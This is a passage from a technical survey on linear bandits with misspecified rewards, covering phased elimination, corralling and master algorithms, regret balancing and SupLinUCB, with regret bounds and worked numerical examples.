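The proof first bounds the prediction error in one phase. The actual sample counts are at least mρ(a), so the matrix G = Σ u(a)aaᵀ satisfies bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ 2d/m for every active action b. The phase has at most 2m rounds. The calculation used for the noiseless case now shows that the deviations shift the prediction for b by at most

ε √(2m · 2d/m) = 2ε√d.

Noise shifts a prediction by at most w = √((4d/m) log(1/α)) with probability at least 1 − 2α. The threshold in step 6 is exactly 2w, which covers the noise in two predictions but not the deviations from linearity.

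Consider what happens if the algorithm drops the best remaining action, a\*. Some other action, b, must have a prediction more than 2w higher. Noise accounts for at most 2w of this difference and the deviations for at most 4ε√d, so

⟨b, θ⟩ ≥ ⟨a\*, θ⟩ − 4ε√d.

The true rewards of the two actions differ from these linear values by at most ε each. The true reward of b is therefore at most

4ε√d + 2ε = 2ε(1 + 2√d)

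below that of a\*. If b is the action with the highest prediction, it also survives the phase. The noise terms have cancelled, so the best remaining reward falls by no more than this amount per phase, however noisy the data.

Any other surviving action has a prediction at most 2w below the highest, so it is also at most 2w below that of a\*. Once the errors in both predictions are included, the action's true reward is at most 4w + 2ε(1 + 2√d) below that of a\*.

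Now number the phases 1, 2, 3 and so on. An action that the algorithm takes in phase ℓ has survived phase ℓ − 1, and the best remaining reward may have fallen in each of the ℓ − 2 phases before that. The loss per round in phase ℓ is therefore at most

4w + 2ε(ℓ − 1)(1 + 2√d),

where w is the value from phase ℓ − 1. Since w shrinks like √(d log(1/α)/m), multiplying it by the length of the phase gives a term of order √(dm log(1/α)). This term grows by a factor of √2 from one phase to the next, so the last phase dominates the sum, which is of order √(dT log(KT)). In the other term, ℓ is at most about log T and the phases contain T rounds in total, which gives εT√d log T.

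The proof also assumes that expected rewards differ by at most 1. The first phase then costs at most 2m, and failures of the confidence intervals add at most about 2 log₂ T to the average regret. Altogether, for some constant C,

R(T) ≤ C ( √(dT log(KT)) + εT√d log T ).

The algorithm never uses ε. The deviations can make it wrongly drop an action, but only when it keeps another whose true reward is nearly as high. The next phase tests all the remaining actions again, with equally reliable predictions.

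The guarantee can still be too weak to be useful. With d = 6 and ε = 0.004, it allows the best remaining reward to fall by 0.047 per phase, which is more than most articles' click rates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCB's bound of √(KT) is also smaller than elimination's εT√d once T exceeds K/(ε²d). For K = 100,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10 million rounds.

Phased elimination also fails on the earlier two-action problem, where the features are 1 and 2 and the rewards are −1 and −0.5. Like LinUCB, it starts with action 2, overestimates action 1 and switches to it permanently. The resulting loss of 0.5 per round equals ε, so it is within the guarantee.

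### What changes if ε is known

The factor log T in the misspecification term arises because the best remaining reward may fall in every phase. If the learner knows ε, it can prevent this by raising the elimination threshold to

4 ( √((d/m) log(1/α)) + ε√d ).

This adds 4ε√d to the original threshold to cover the effect of the deviations on two predictions. With high probability, the action with the highest linear value ⟨a, θ⟩ then survives every phase, and its true reward is at most 2ε below the best. (Lattimore and colleagues state that the best action itself survives. The argument supports this if the threshold is raised by another 2ε.) The possible losses no longer accumulate over the phases, and regret is of order √(dT log(KT)) + εT√d.

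Knowing ε improves the worst-case bound, but it doesn't reduce regret on every problem, because a higher threshold also keeps bad actions for longer. In the three-action example, the new threshold never falls below 0.57, so the algorithm drops nothing and divides its samples between actions 1 and 2 forever. With rewards of 0.56 and 0.54, its regret averages 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 107,000 for the version that does not use ε. But with rewards of 0.60 and 0.50, its regret is 50,000, compared with 7,500 for the other version.

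### Computing cost

The most expensive step is finding the design. The standard method is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves some weight to the action with the largest aᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a. As the calculation for the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows, this is the move that increases log det G(ρ) fastest. From a suitable starting point, a design with g(ρ) ≤ 2d takes on the order of Kd² log log d operations. The learner needs at most about log T designs, so the total cost is of order

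Kd² log log d · log T + Td².

For K = 100,000 and d = 100, computing one design takes roughly 1.5 billion operations, ignoring constants. A site can do this between phases, while LinUCB has to compare all available actions in every round. But the learner has to examine every action's features to find a design, which becomes impractical if, for example, the actions are all combinations of many components.

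### Why changing action sets are a problem

Phased elimination requires taking each action in the design as often as planned, but a news site, for example, can't ask the same visitor to return 500 times. Dropping actions permanently also makes less sense if the best available action changes from round to round.

The guarantee on prediction errors also fails, because it covers only actions inside the design's ellipsoid. In the contextual example where LinUCB fails, only the actions (ε, 0) and (0, ε) are available in the first half, and (2, 1) appears later. Sampling the first two equally gives G(ρ) = (ε²/2)I, so aᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a is 10/ε² for (2, 1), far above the limit of 2d = 4. The deviations can then shift its prediction by up to ε√(10/ε²), or about 3.2, however small ε is. Lattimore and colleagues therefore use a modified LinUCB for changing action sets, which requires ε as an input. Other methods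 avoid this requirement by combining or redesigning algorithms.

### Action sets that follow a Markov chain

If the action sets change at random and the learner cannot influence them, the learner can turn the problem into one with a fixed action set. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* does this for action sets that follow a Markov chain, where the distribution of the next set depends only on the current one. Earlier work covered sets that are independent from round to round.

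In this reduction, the learner chooses among weight vectors instead of actions. For a weight vector v, it takes whichever available action v ranks highest. Over the long-run distribution of action sets, the average feature vector of the actions it takes is

h(v) = E[ the action a in 𝒜 with the largest ⟨a, v⟩ ].

If rewards are linear, the average reward of following v is ⟨h(v), θ⟩. An ordinary linear bandit algorithm can therefore treat the vectors h(v) as a fixed set of actions. When the algorithm selects h(v), the learner takes the best available action according to v and reports the reward as if it came from h(v). The difference between the actual action and the average action h(v) acts as extra noise.

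With a Markov chain, this extra noise may not average out, because the algorithm's latest choices depend on recent action sets, which are related to the current one. The learner therefore withholds each reward from the algorithm for slightly more than log T/(1 − β) rounds, where β is between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the influence of the chain's current state fades. For β = 0.8 and a million rounds, the delay is about 70 rounds. The remaining bias is less than a constant divided by T, and the analysis treats it as a very small deviation from linearity. In expectation, the reduction adds about twice the delay to the regret of the underlying algorithm.

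Robustness to misspecification matters more if the long-run distribution is unknown. The learner then has to estimate h(v) by averaging over the action sets it has seen so far, and errors in h(v) act as deviations from linearity. It restarts phased elimination in successively longer epochs, each with a better estimate of h(v) and a known bound on its error. This bound falls like 1/√t, so the deviations add only a term of order √T to the regret. The total is of order

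d √( T log T / (1 − β) )

with probability at least 1 − 1/T, provided that d is not very small and the chain does not change too slowly. If the true rewards also deviate from linearity by up to ε, this adds a term of order ε√d T log T, and knowing ε again removes the logarithm.

The experiments use recordings of a vehicle driving around nine microphones for about 20 minutes. In each round, the learner selects one, two or three microphones, which gives 129 actions with 25 features each. The reward is higher when the selected microphones are close to the vehicle. A linear function of the features is off by up to 0.32, but by less than 0.13 in 99% of cases. During a million rounds of replayed data, the reduction had higher regret than LinUCB at first but lower regret by the end.

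This result supports the reduction more than it supports elimination. Phased elimination required too much computation for this problem, so the experiments used LinUCB on the surrogate actions. LinUCB has no comparable guarantee under misspecification. The exploration bonus was also capped in this version of LinUCB but not in the LinUCB baseline, so some of the difference may come from the cap.

### Finding every near-best action

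Sometimes the goal is a list of good actions instead of a high total reward. A drug company, for example, may want several promising compounds, because the most potent one could turn out to have side effects. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* adapts elimination to this goal with an algorithm called LinFACT. (The ε in the title is the tolerance for being near the best. Here ε remains the misspecification level.)

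LinFACT looks for all actions whose expected reward is at least a cut-off, the best expected reward minus the tolerance. In phase r, it samples from an optimal design until every prediction is accurate to within 2⁻ʳ, assuming linear rewards. It then computes an interval for the cut-off and one for each action's expected reward. It accepts an action whose interval lies entirely above the cut-off's interval and rejects one whose interval lies entirely below. Accepted actions can stay active because LinFACT uses the best action to locate the cut-off. It stops once it has classified every action.

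The number of samples grows like d/h², up to logarithms, where h is the smallest distance between any action's reward and the cut-off. Misspecification effectively reduces this distance to h − 2ε√d, and a variant called LinFACT-MIS has a guarantee only if this effective distance is positive. With d = 25 and h = 0.1, ε must be below 0.01. An ε of 0.005 halves the effective distance and so quadruples the number of samples in the bound.

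LinFACT-MIS replaces ordinary least squares with a search for the rewards that best match the observed averages while staying within ε of a linear function. One version of its analysis measures errors from the best linear fit to the actions sampled so far, instead of from a fixed θ, so the confidence intervals do not have to widen as data accumulates. This version's sample bound contains log(6ᵈK/δ) where the other version's has log(K/δ), with δ the allowed probability of a wrong answer. The paper describes the two bounds as having the same order, but for K = 960, d = 21 and δ = 0.1, this change makes the bound about five times larger.

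The paper also proposes widening every interval by ε√d if ε is known. This added margin never shrinks, so even with perfectly accurate predictions, LinFACT cannot classify an action whose reward is less than 2ε√d from the cut-off. If there is such an action, LinFACT never stops, so the paper's statement that it needs no more phases than with linear rewards cannot be true in general.

The two versions of LinFACT for linear rewards performed well in the experiments. One uses the design described above, and the other minimises the largest variance of the predicted difference between two actions, which matters more for ranking them. On simulated problems where some actions fell just short of the cut-off, the two were about equally accurate, but the second needed fewer samples. The first did better when all the other actions were clearly worse.

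The goal of the drug experiment was to find the 20 best of 960 possible compounds, each built by choosing one of several chemical groups at each of five sites on a molecule. In ten trials at each of nine error levels, nearly all the compounds LinFACT selected were correct, and it used fewer samples than two competing methods. It finished within a minute, while they took about four times as long. But the experiment uses a model in which each chemical group adds a fixed amount to the compound's potency, so it satisfies the linear assumption. LinFACT-MIS was not among the algorithms tested, so the evidence for its performance on misspecified rewards is only theoretical.

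## How can several copies of an algorithm be combined when the size of the error is unknown?

When the available actions change from round to round, LinUCB with a larger bonus limits the harm caused by nonlinear rewards, but it requires knowing the error level ε. When ε is unknown, one can instead run about log T copies of an algorithm, each tuned to a different error level, under a master algorithm that learns which copy to follow. Foster and colleagues used this approach, called corralling, on a problem that Lattimore and colleagues had left open. They proved regret of order d√T log T + ε√d T for changing action sets, where ε is the average misspecification level over the contexts that occur.

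### Why the learner cannot measure ε

If a learner starts with a small guess for ε and doubles it only when the data contradict it, the guess can stay too small. Suppose two actions have the same single feature, 1, and the learner has tried only the first, whose expected reward is 0.5. Then ε is 0 if the second action's expected reward is also 0.5, but 0.2 if it is 0.9. The learner has seen the same rewards in both cases.

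The learner can infer a lower bound on ε from how far the observed rewards are from the closest linear model, but not an upper bound, because an untried action may deviate more. A master algorithm instead compares the rewards the learner earns when it acts on different guesses of ε.

### From regression to action choices

Foster and colleagues build on SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2020. SquareCB turns any online regression method into a bandit algorithm. In each round, the regression method predicts the reward of each available action, SquareCB uses the predictions to choose an action, and the regression method updates using the observed reward. The analysis assumes that the regression method's total squared error exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most Reg_Sq, whatever actions SquareCB takes. For linear models with weights of length at most 1, online Newton step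 has Reg_Sq of order d log T.

With K actions, SquareCB chooses by inverse-gap weighting. Let gᵢ be the difference between the highest predicted reward and the prediction for action i. Each action other than the one with the highest prediction gets probability

1 / (K + γgᵢ),

and the one with the highest prediction gets the rest. The learning rate γ controls exploration. At γ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and a large γ concentrates on the highest prediction. For three articles with predicted click rates of 5%, 4% and 1%, and γ = 1,000, the probabilities are 90%, 7.7% and 2.3%.

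With these probabilities, the expected loss can be large only if the prediction errors are also large, and the regression method can learn from those errors. Let θ̂ be the predicted weights and θ any other weight vector. If θ gave the true rewards, the expected loss in a round would be at most the sum of a term of order K/γ and γ/4 times the expected squared difference between the predictions of θ̂ and θ for the chosen action. This bound holds for every θ, so SquareCB, unlike LinUCB, does not need a confidence ellipsoid that contains the right weights.

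### Sampling from large action sets

The term K/γ makes inverse-gap weighting unsuitable for large action sets. Foster and colleagues show that it approximates the solution of an optimisation problem, and they extend that problem to actions with d features. Their algorithm, SquareCB.Lin, picks the probability distribution p over the available actions that maximises

⟨ā, θ̂⟩ + (1/γ) log det Cov(p),

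where ā is the average feature vector under p and Cov(p) is the covariance matrix of the features. The first term favours high predicted rewards, and the second favours spreading the samples in all directions. If all predictions are equal, only the second term matters, and the problem is closely related to finding an optimal design.

Suppose there are 10,000 actions, each with one feature, and the features are evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The estimated weight is 0.05, and γ = 1,000. For any given average feature, the variance is largest if the algorithm samples only the two extremes, so it never takes the actions in between. It takes the action with feature 1 about 99% of the time and the action with feature −1 the other 1%. With the same γ, inverse-gap weighting would choose almost uniformly among all the actions.

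For every θ and every available action a\*, the new rule guarantees

⟨a\* − ā, θ⟩ ≤ d/γ + (γ/4) E[⟨a, θ̂ − θ⟩²],

where the expectation is over an action a drawn from p. The number of actions no longer appears in the bound, but it still affects the computing time. The learner has to solve a new optimisation problem in every round, in time proportional to the number of available actions. Phased elimination needs only one design per phase.

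### How the best learning rate depends on ε

Let θ now be the weights that attain the average misspecification level. Replacing the true rewards with the linear values given by θ changes the regret by at most 2εT. We still need to bound the total squared difference between the algorithm's predictions and those of θ.

Let eₜ be this difference for the action taken in round t. The algorithm's squared error on the observed reward exceeds that of θ by eₜ² − 2eₜΔ(aₜ) on average, and over all rounds this excess adds up to at most Reg_Sq. Since 2eₜΔ(aₜ) is at most eₜ²/2 + 2Δ(aₜ)², it follows that

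E[ Σₜ eₜ² ] ≤ 2 Reg_Sq + 4ε²T.

Adding up the guarantee for each round then gives

R(T) ≤ dT/γ + (γ/2) Reg_Sq + γε²T + 2εT.

The first term is the cost of exploring, and the next two are the cost of trusting inaccurate predictions. The learning rate

γ = √( dT / (Reg_Sq + ε²T) )

balances them, and regret is then at most 2√(dT · Reg_Sq) + 2ε√d T + 2εT. (Foster and colleagues print ε instead of ε²T in this formula. With that rate, the term γε²T could be of order ε²T^(3/2), which eventually exceeds T. The algorithm they use for the copies limits γ correctly.) *Taming the Monster Every Context* uses a learning rate of the same form for a different regression-based method, which therefore also has to know ε.

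In a long run, γ levels off at about √d/ε, so the learner keeps exploring at a steady rate. If the learner assumes a level ε′ instead of ε, the misspecification term becomes

(ε′/ε + ε/ε′) · ε√d T.

A guess that is 100 times too large or too small makes the sum in brackets about 50 times as large as the correct value would. But a guess within a factor of e ≈ 2.7 raises the sum only from 2 to at most 3.1, so the learner needs only a rough idea of ε.

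### Running the copies under a master

Foster and colleagues run M = ⌊log T⌋ copies of SquareCB.Lin, each tuned to a different error level from e⁻¹, e⁻², …, e⁻ᴹ. With a million rounds, there are 13 copies, with levels from 0.37 down to about 0.000002. One of these is close enough to the true level, ε. If ε is below 1/T, the smallest level works because its misspecification term is only of order √d.

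The master is itself a bandit algorithm whose actions are the copies. In each round, it proceeds as follows.

1. It draws one copy at random from its current probabilities.
2. The selected copy chooses an action, observes the reward and updates its predictions.
3. The master observes the same reward and updates its probabilities.

The other copies learn nothing in that round. A copy that would do well after enough training may therefore start badly, get selected less often, and never catch up. An ordinary bandit algorithm is unsuitable as the master because it is designed for actions whose rewards don't depend on how often they have been taken.

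The analysis measures the effect of this neglect by weighting each round in which a copy plays by 1/q, where q is the probability that the master selected that copy. On average, these weights make up for the rounds in which other copies play. The weighted regret therefore shows how the copy would do if the master followed it in every round but let it learn only from the rounds it actually gets. The total regret is this weighted regret plus the master's regret compared with that copy.

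Let ρ be the largest value of 1/q so far. If the master's probability of selecting a copy has ever dropped to 1%, that copy's ρ is at least 100. The table compares the bound for a copy under the master with the bound for the same algorithm running alone.

| Source of regret | Running alone | Under the master |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | dT/γ | dT/γ |
| Learning the weights | (γ/2) Reg_Sq | (γρ/2) Reg_Sq |
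| Deviations from linearity | γε²T + 2εT | γε²T + 2εT |

The regret from learning is multiplied by ρ because it is a fixed total that may fall entirely in rounds with the largest weight. The deviations occur in every round, so their total is not multiplied in this way. A copy that plays in a tenth of the rounds encounters about a tenth of the deviations, each with a weight of 10, so the weighted total is about the same as if it had played in every round. This argument requires that the contexts and action sets do not depend on the learner's choices, but they can otherwise be arbitrary.

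Each copy lowers its learning rate as ρ grows, using

γ = min( √d/ε′, √( dT / (ρ · Reg_Sq) ) ),

where ε′ is the level it assumes. Its weighted regret is then at most

(3/2) √ρ · √(dT · Reg_Sq) + (ε′/ε + ε/ε′) ε√d T + 2εT,

with the average of √ρ in place of √ρ, since ρ is random.

### How the master makes up for neglect

The factor √ρ could be very large if the master rarely selects the best copy. Agarwal and colleagues solved this problem in 2017 with a master called CORRAL. Foster and colleagues use a simpler version. Whenever a copy's probability falls to a new low, the master adds a bonus to that copy's record, which makes it harder for the probability to fall further. The total bonus grows in proportion to √ρ.

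Let B = (3/2)√(dT · Reg_Sq), the factor that multiplies √ρ in a copy's weighted regret. With bonuses scaled to B, the master's regret compared with any one copy is at most

4√(2MT) + 2√M · B − √ρ · B,

again with the average of √ρ. The last term is negative because the master judges a neglected copy by its rewards plus the bonuses. This exactly cancels the term √ρ · B in the copy's weighted regret. For example, if the probability of one of 13 copies falls from 1/13 to 1/1,300, the regret bound for learning becomes ten times as large, and so does the negative term.

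Giving bonuses adds little to the master's regret because the master only gives them to copies it is unlikely to select. The bonuses to a single copy add at most B/√M, and those to all M copies add at most √M · B. The other √M · B comes from the bonuses the copies start with.

Adding the two parts, with the copy whose level is closest to the truth, gives

R(T) ≤ 4√(2MT) + 3√(M · dT · Reg_Sq) + (ε′/ε + ε/ε′) ε√d T + 2εT.

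Since M is about log T and Reg_Sq is of order d log T, regret is of order

d√T log T + ε√d T.

Not knowing ε therefore multiplies the first term by only √(log T) and doesn't change the order of the misspecification term. Constants add to the increase. For 100 million rounds there are 18 copies, and the factor in front of √(dT · Reg_Sq) is about 13, compared with at most 2 for a single copy with the right tuning. For a fixed action set, phased elimination is often the better choice despite its extra log T in the misspecification term, because its first term is smaller unless the number of actions is enormous.

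Foster and colleagues also show that the bound can be improved when the actions in each set differ in only a few directions. On a news site, for instance, the actions available for one visitor may all share the visitor's features and differ only in the article's features. If the available actions differ in d′ directions on average, d′ can replace d in the bound, except for the d in Reg_Sq. The learner doesn't need to know d′ in advance. It can use doubling because, unlike ε, the dimension of each action set is visible before the learner acts.

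### Smoothed copies of LinUCB

Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, apply CORRAL to copies of LinUCB with the ε-dependent bonus, each assuming a different ε. They wrap each copy in a procedure called smoothing, without changing LinUCB itself.

A copy whose total regret is bounded can still do well for a long time and then badly for a while, which could mislead the master algorithm. Smoothing evens out the losses by having the selected copy play twice.

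1. The copy chooses an action as usual and learns from the reward.
2. It picks one of its past decision rules at random, applies it to a new action set, and reports that reward to the master.

If a copy has total regret of at most U(s) after s plays, a random choice among its past rules loses about U(s)/s on average. This average falls as the copy gains experience. Smoothing requires action sets drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so that the past rules face the same distribution when they are reused. The method of Foster and colleagues does not need this assumption. Smoothing also requires storing every past rule, which for LinUCB means storing an estimate and a matrix from every round.

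Smoothing also gives a short explanation of why neglect does not increase the misspecification term. A copy that the master selects with probability 1/ρ plays about T/ρ times. If the master had followed it throughout, while it learned only from those plays, its regret would be about ρU(T/ρ). For LinUCB with the right ε, U(s) is about d√s + ε√d s, so

ρU(T/ρ) = d√(ρT) + ε√d T.

Only the learning term grows with ρ, and CORRAL's negative regret offsets that growth. The total is again of order d√T + ε√d T, up to logarithms. The paper's grid of error levels starts at 1 and doubles, so it is not useful when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Starting the grid at about 1/√T fixes this, because an error of that size adds only about √(dT) to the regret.

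For a fixed action set, Pacchiano and colleagues combine one copy of UCB with one copy of phased elimination. If √K is larger than d, regret is of order

min( K√T/d, d√T + ε√d T ),

up to logarithms. The learner then has low regret on linear problems and sublinear regret on all others, without testing for linearity. The term K√T/d is close to the best possible for such an algorithm, but it is larger than UCB's own bound of √(KT).

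Their experiment also combines UCB and LinUCB, instead of copies of one algorithm with different values of ε. It has 50 actions with two features each, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one case the rewards are linear, with random weights between 0 and 1. In the other, each action's expected reward is a random number between 0 and 10, unrelated to its features. Over 500 runs of each case, LinUCB did better on the linear rewards and UCB on the unrelated ones. This is an easy test for a master. In nearly every draw of the unrelated rewards, any linear fit is off by more than 3 for at least one action, so the two algorithms should differ clearly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about choosing between similar error levels.

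### Regret balancing

A learner can also compare copies without random selection or bonuses. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan, 2020) proposes estimating each algorithm's regret and dividing the rounds so that the algorithms have similar regret. This method needs an upper bound on the regret of the best algorithm. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each algorithm its own regret bound, which may be false.

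For a copy of LinUCB that assumes error level εᵢ, the regret bound after n plays is about Rᵢ(n) = d√n + εᵢ√d n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method repeats two steps.

1. Play the copy whose bound Rᵢ(nᵢ) is currently lowest, where nᵢ is the number of times it has played.
2. Drop copy i if its average reward plus Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ is below the average reward of some other copy, after allowing for noise.

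If copy i's bound is true, its average reward plus Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ is at least the best achievable average reward, apart from noise. No other copy's average reward can exceed that best value, again apart from noise, so with high probability the method drops only copies whose bounds are false.

Suppose d = 4 and two copies assume error levels of 0.001 and 0.1. By the time the second has played 10,000 times, the first has played about 233,000 times, and the bounds on their total losses are both about 2,400. The first copy's bound therefore implies a loss of at most about 0.01 per round. If the second copy's average reward is higher by clearly more than that, the first copy's bound is false and the method drops that copy.

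A copy with a false bound may also survive, but only if its average reward is not much lower than that of a copy with a true bound. The resulting loss per round is therefore of order ε√d once the learning costs have faded. For M copies, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues prove regret of order

M(d√T + ε√d T) + Md²,

up to logarithms. The factor M, which is about log T, also applies to the misspecification term, so this guarantee is slightly weaker than that of Foster and colleagues. In return, the method is simpler and does not have to store past decision rules. The basic version assumes random contexts. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) extends regret balancing to adversarial rewards by selecting algorithms at random with fixed probabilities and weighting their rewards accordingly.

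All these methods divide the data among the copies. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) notes that separately updated candidates would choose different actions, so an inactive candidate may depend on data the learner never collected. For a related problem with corrupted rewards, the paper gives all candidates the same estimate, and the master compares only their current recommendations. The version without extra exploration still requires the learner to follow these recommendations often enough.

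### Trying the levels one after another

Safe-FALCON, the algorithm that tests for lost reward, adapts to an unknown ε without copies or a master. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use inverse-gap weighting with a learning rate γ that increases from stage to stage. While γ is below about √K/ε, regret falls as fast as if the model were correct. Once γ exceeds that level, regret may rise again.

This value of γ is also where SquareCB's learning rate should level off. In effect, Safe-FALCON tries the error levels from large to small and returns to an earlier one if rewards fall. It avoids the factor of √(log T) that a master would add, and it can use any standard regression method that works on batches of data. But it requires random contexts, and its misspecification term is ε√K T, so it suits problems with few actions.

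Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove that this term is the best possible for a large class of methods, those whose choices depend on the context only through the model's predictions. If ε is at most 1/√(2K), there is a problem on which every such method loses on the order of ε√K per round.

### Why an unknown dimension is harder

The same approach works less well if the learner does not know how many features matter. Suppose only the first d\* features have non-zero weights. One copy of LinUCB could use 1 feature, another 2, another 4 and so on. The copy with just enough features would have regret of about d\*√T if it ran alone. But setting the master's bonuses requires knowing the best copy's regret from learning, which differs from copy to copy when the dimension is unknown. When only ε is unknown, the copies differ only in the misspecification term, which is not multiplied when the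 master rarely selects a copy.

Regret balancing shows how the extra regret arises. Suppose one copy uses 1 feature and has a claimed regret bound of √n, while the other uses the correct 10 features and has a claimed bound of 10√n. To keep the two bounds equal, the learner plays the larger copy in only about 1% of the rounds. After a million rounds, that copy has played about 10,000 times and may have lost up to 0.1 per round on average. The smaller copy can therefore lose about 0.1 per round without detection, or about 100,000 in total. The larger copy alone would have had regret of about 10,000.

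Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, generalise the master of Foster and colleagues to copies with different learning costs. For copies with regret d_m√T, the learner picks a number c in advance, and regret compared with copy m is of order

max( c, d_m²/c ) · √T,

ignoring the number of copies. The table gives the factor in front of √T.

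| Number of features that matter | If the learner knew this number | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

No choice of c is best in every row. Marinov and Zimmert prove that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable for general contextual bandits, where the learner competes with the best policy in a class and does not know which of several nested classes contains it. If regret is c√T for the smallest class, it must be at least of order (log N / c)√T for some larger class with N policies, up to logarithmic factors and as long as this is below T. For purely random problems, their bound applies to algorithms that choose a policy before seeing the current context.

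This settles a question for which Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo had offered $300. They asked whether some α between 1/2 and 1 allows regret of order (log N)^(1−α) · T^α for all classes at once. With α = 2/3 and a million rounds, regret for the smallest class would be about 10,000, so c is 10. For a class with log N = 5,000, the target is about 171,000, which is unreachable because the lower bound is about 500,000.

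Linear models have more structure, but similar limits apply. With finite action sets, the best regret for a known dimension d\* is of order √(d\*T). Marinov and Zimmert cite a result of Zhu and Nowak (2021) that no algorithm can achieve this for every unknown d\* without further assumptions. OSOM and ModCB avoid part of the difficulty by assuming that the features vary enough. Without that assumption, corralling about log d smoothed copies of LinUCB gives regret of order d\*√T (*Interactive Machine Learning*).

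Even choosing between two algorithms can cause unavoidable regret. Pacchiano and colleagues construct a case where one algorithm always takes the best action and the other loses about 1/(√t log t) in round t. The difference shrinks so fast that a master can never reliably identify the better algorithm, and its regret is at least of order √T/log T. This lower bound does not affect the worst-case bound with unknown ε, which already contains d√T. But if one of the algorithms has regret that grows only like log T, a master can lose that advantage.

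Pacchiano and colleagues also handle the case where both the dimension and ε are unknown by running one copy for each combination of candidate values. For infinite action sets, the regret is of order d\*²√T + ε√d T, up to logarithmic factors. Not knowing the dimension raises the learning term from d\*√T to d\*²√T, while the misspecification term keeps its usual order.

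## Can one algorithm adapt to changing action sets without knowing the error?

SupLinUCB, a 2011 variant of LinUCB, adapts to an unknown error level ε without a master algorithm or a list of guesses for ε, even when the available actions change from round to round. *A Parameter-Free Algorithm for Misspecified Linear Contextual Bandits* (Takemura, Ito and colleagues, 2021) proves that a slightly modified version has regret of order √(dT log K) + ε√d T with high probability, up to logarithms of d and T. The guarantee covers finite action sets that do not depend on the learner's earlier choices.

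### How SupLinUCB works

Chu and colleagues designed SupLinUCB to get around a difficulty in analysing LinUCB, not to handle misspecification. The rewards in LinUCB's regression are not independent, which is why OFUL's ellipsoid has to be about √d times wider than ordinary confidence intervals. SupLinUCB divides its data among levels so that the rewards within each level are independent. About ½ log₂ T levels are enough, which is 10 for a million rounds.

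In each round, SupLinUCB starts at level s = 1 with all available actions.

1. It fits a regularised least-squares regression to the rounds stored in level s only. For each remaining action, it computes a predicted reward and a width α‖a‖, where ‖a‖ comes from that level's own matrix G and α = √(½ log(2TK/δ)).
2. If every width is at most 1/√T, it takes the action with the highest prediction plus width and does not store the round.
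3. Otherwise, if some width is above 2⁻ˢ, it takes an action with such a width and stores the round in level s.
4. If all widths are at most 2⁻ˢ, it drops every action whose prediction plus width is more than 2¹⁻ˢ below the highest. It then returns to step 1 at level s + 1 with the remaining actions.

Suppose three articles reach level 3 with predictions of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20, all with a width of 0.1. The widths are below the limit of 2⁻³ = 0.125, so SupLinUCB compares the articles. It drops the third because its prediction is 0.30 below the first article's, more than the allowed 0.25. At level 4 the width limit is 0.0625. If the second article has a width of 0.08 there, SupLinUCB shows it and stores the result in that level.

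Dropping an action affects only the current round. For the next visitor, the algorithm starts again at level 1 with a full set of articles, so it suits changing action sets better than phased elimination does.

The rewards in a level are independent because they do not affect which rounds the level stores. That choice depends on the level's widths, which are computed from features alone, and on which actions the lower levels have dropped.

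### Where ε enters

Deviations can shift a least-squares prediction for an action b by up to ε√n ‖b‖, where n is the number of rounds in the regression. In SupLinUCB, n cannot grow freely. Every round in level s has ‖aₜ‖ > 2⁻ˢ/α, and the squares ‖aₜ‖² in a level add up to at most 2d log(1 + T/d) if λ = 1 and features have length at most 1. The number of rounds in level s is therefore at most

n_s = 2dα² · 4ˢ · log(1 + T/d).

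SupLinUCB uses level s to compare actions only when their widths are at most 2⁻ˢ, so ‖b‖ is at most 2⁻ˢ/α. The shift in a prediction is then at most

ε √n_s · 2⁻ˢ/α = ε √( 2d log(1 + T/d) ).

Both α and 2ˢ cancel, so the same limit holds at every level. Higher levels store more data, but they compare only actions whose reward estimates are more certain.

LinUCB has no such limit, because its regression includes all past rounds. Many of those rounds may add almost no information, yet they still contribute to the bias. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, attribute LinUCB's vulnerability to this unselective use of data.

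The earlier contextual example, in which LinUCB wrongly rejects (2, 1) in favour of (0, 0), shows the difference. In SupLinUCB, the width of (2, 1) at any level is about √5/ε times that of the first-half actions (ε, 0) and (0, ε), or 22 times for ε = 0.1. This width exceeds the level's limit, so SupLinUCB takes (2, 1) however low its predicted reward, and observes a reward of 1/2. It drops (0, 0) at level 2. Since (0, 0) has zero width, SupLinUCB never takes it to explore either, so the algorithm's regret is zero.

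Like phased elimination, SupLinUCB fails on the earlier two-action problem, though its guarantee allows this failure. If we ignore noise, it drops the better action by level 4 in every round.

### From one level to the regret bound

As in phased elimination, a level can drop the best remaining action only if it keeps another that is nearly as good. The loss from this is at most

2ε ( 1 + √( 2d log(1 + T/d) ) )

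per level, and the losses add up over the levels. Apart from them, an action that reaches level s is at most 8 · 2⁻ˢ below the best. The limit on n_s implies that the n_s rounds stored there cost at most of order α√(d n_s log T) in total. Adding up the levels gives √(dT log K), up to logarithms of T, with √(log K) coming from α.

*Low-Rank Bandits via Tight Two-to-Infinity Singular Subspace Recovery* (2024) states a simplified version of the theorem of Takemura and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most

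C ( R√(dT log K) + ε√d T + d r_max ) · log(T + 1) · log( 1 + TS²/(dR²) ),

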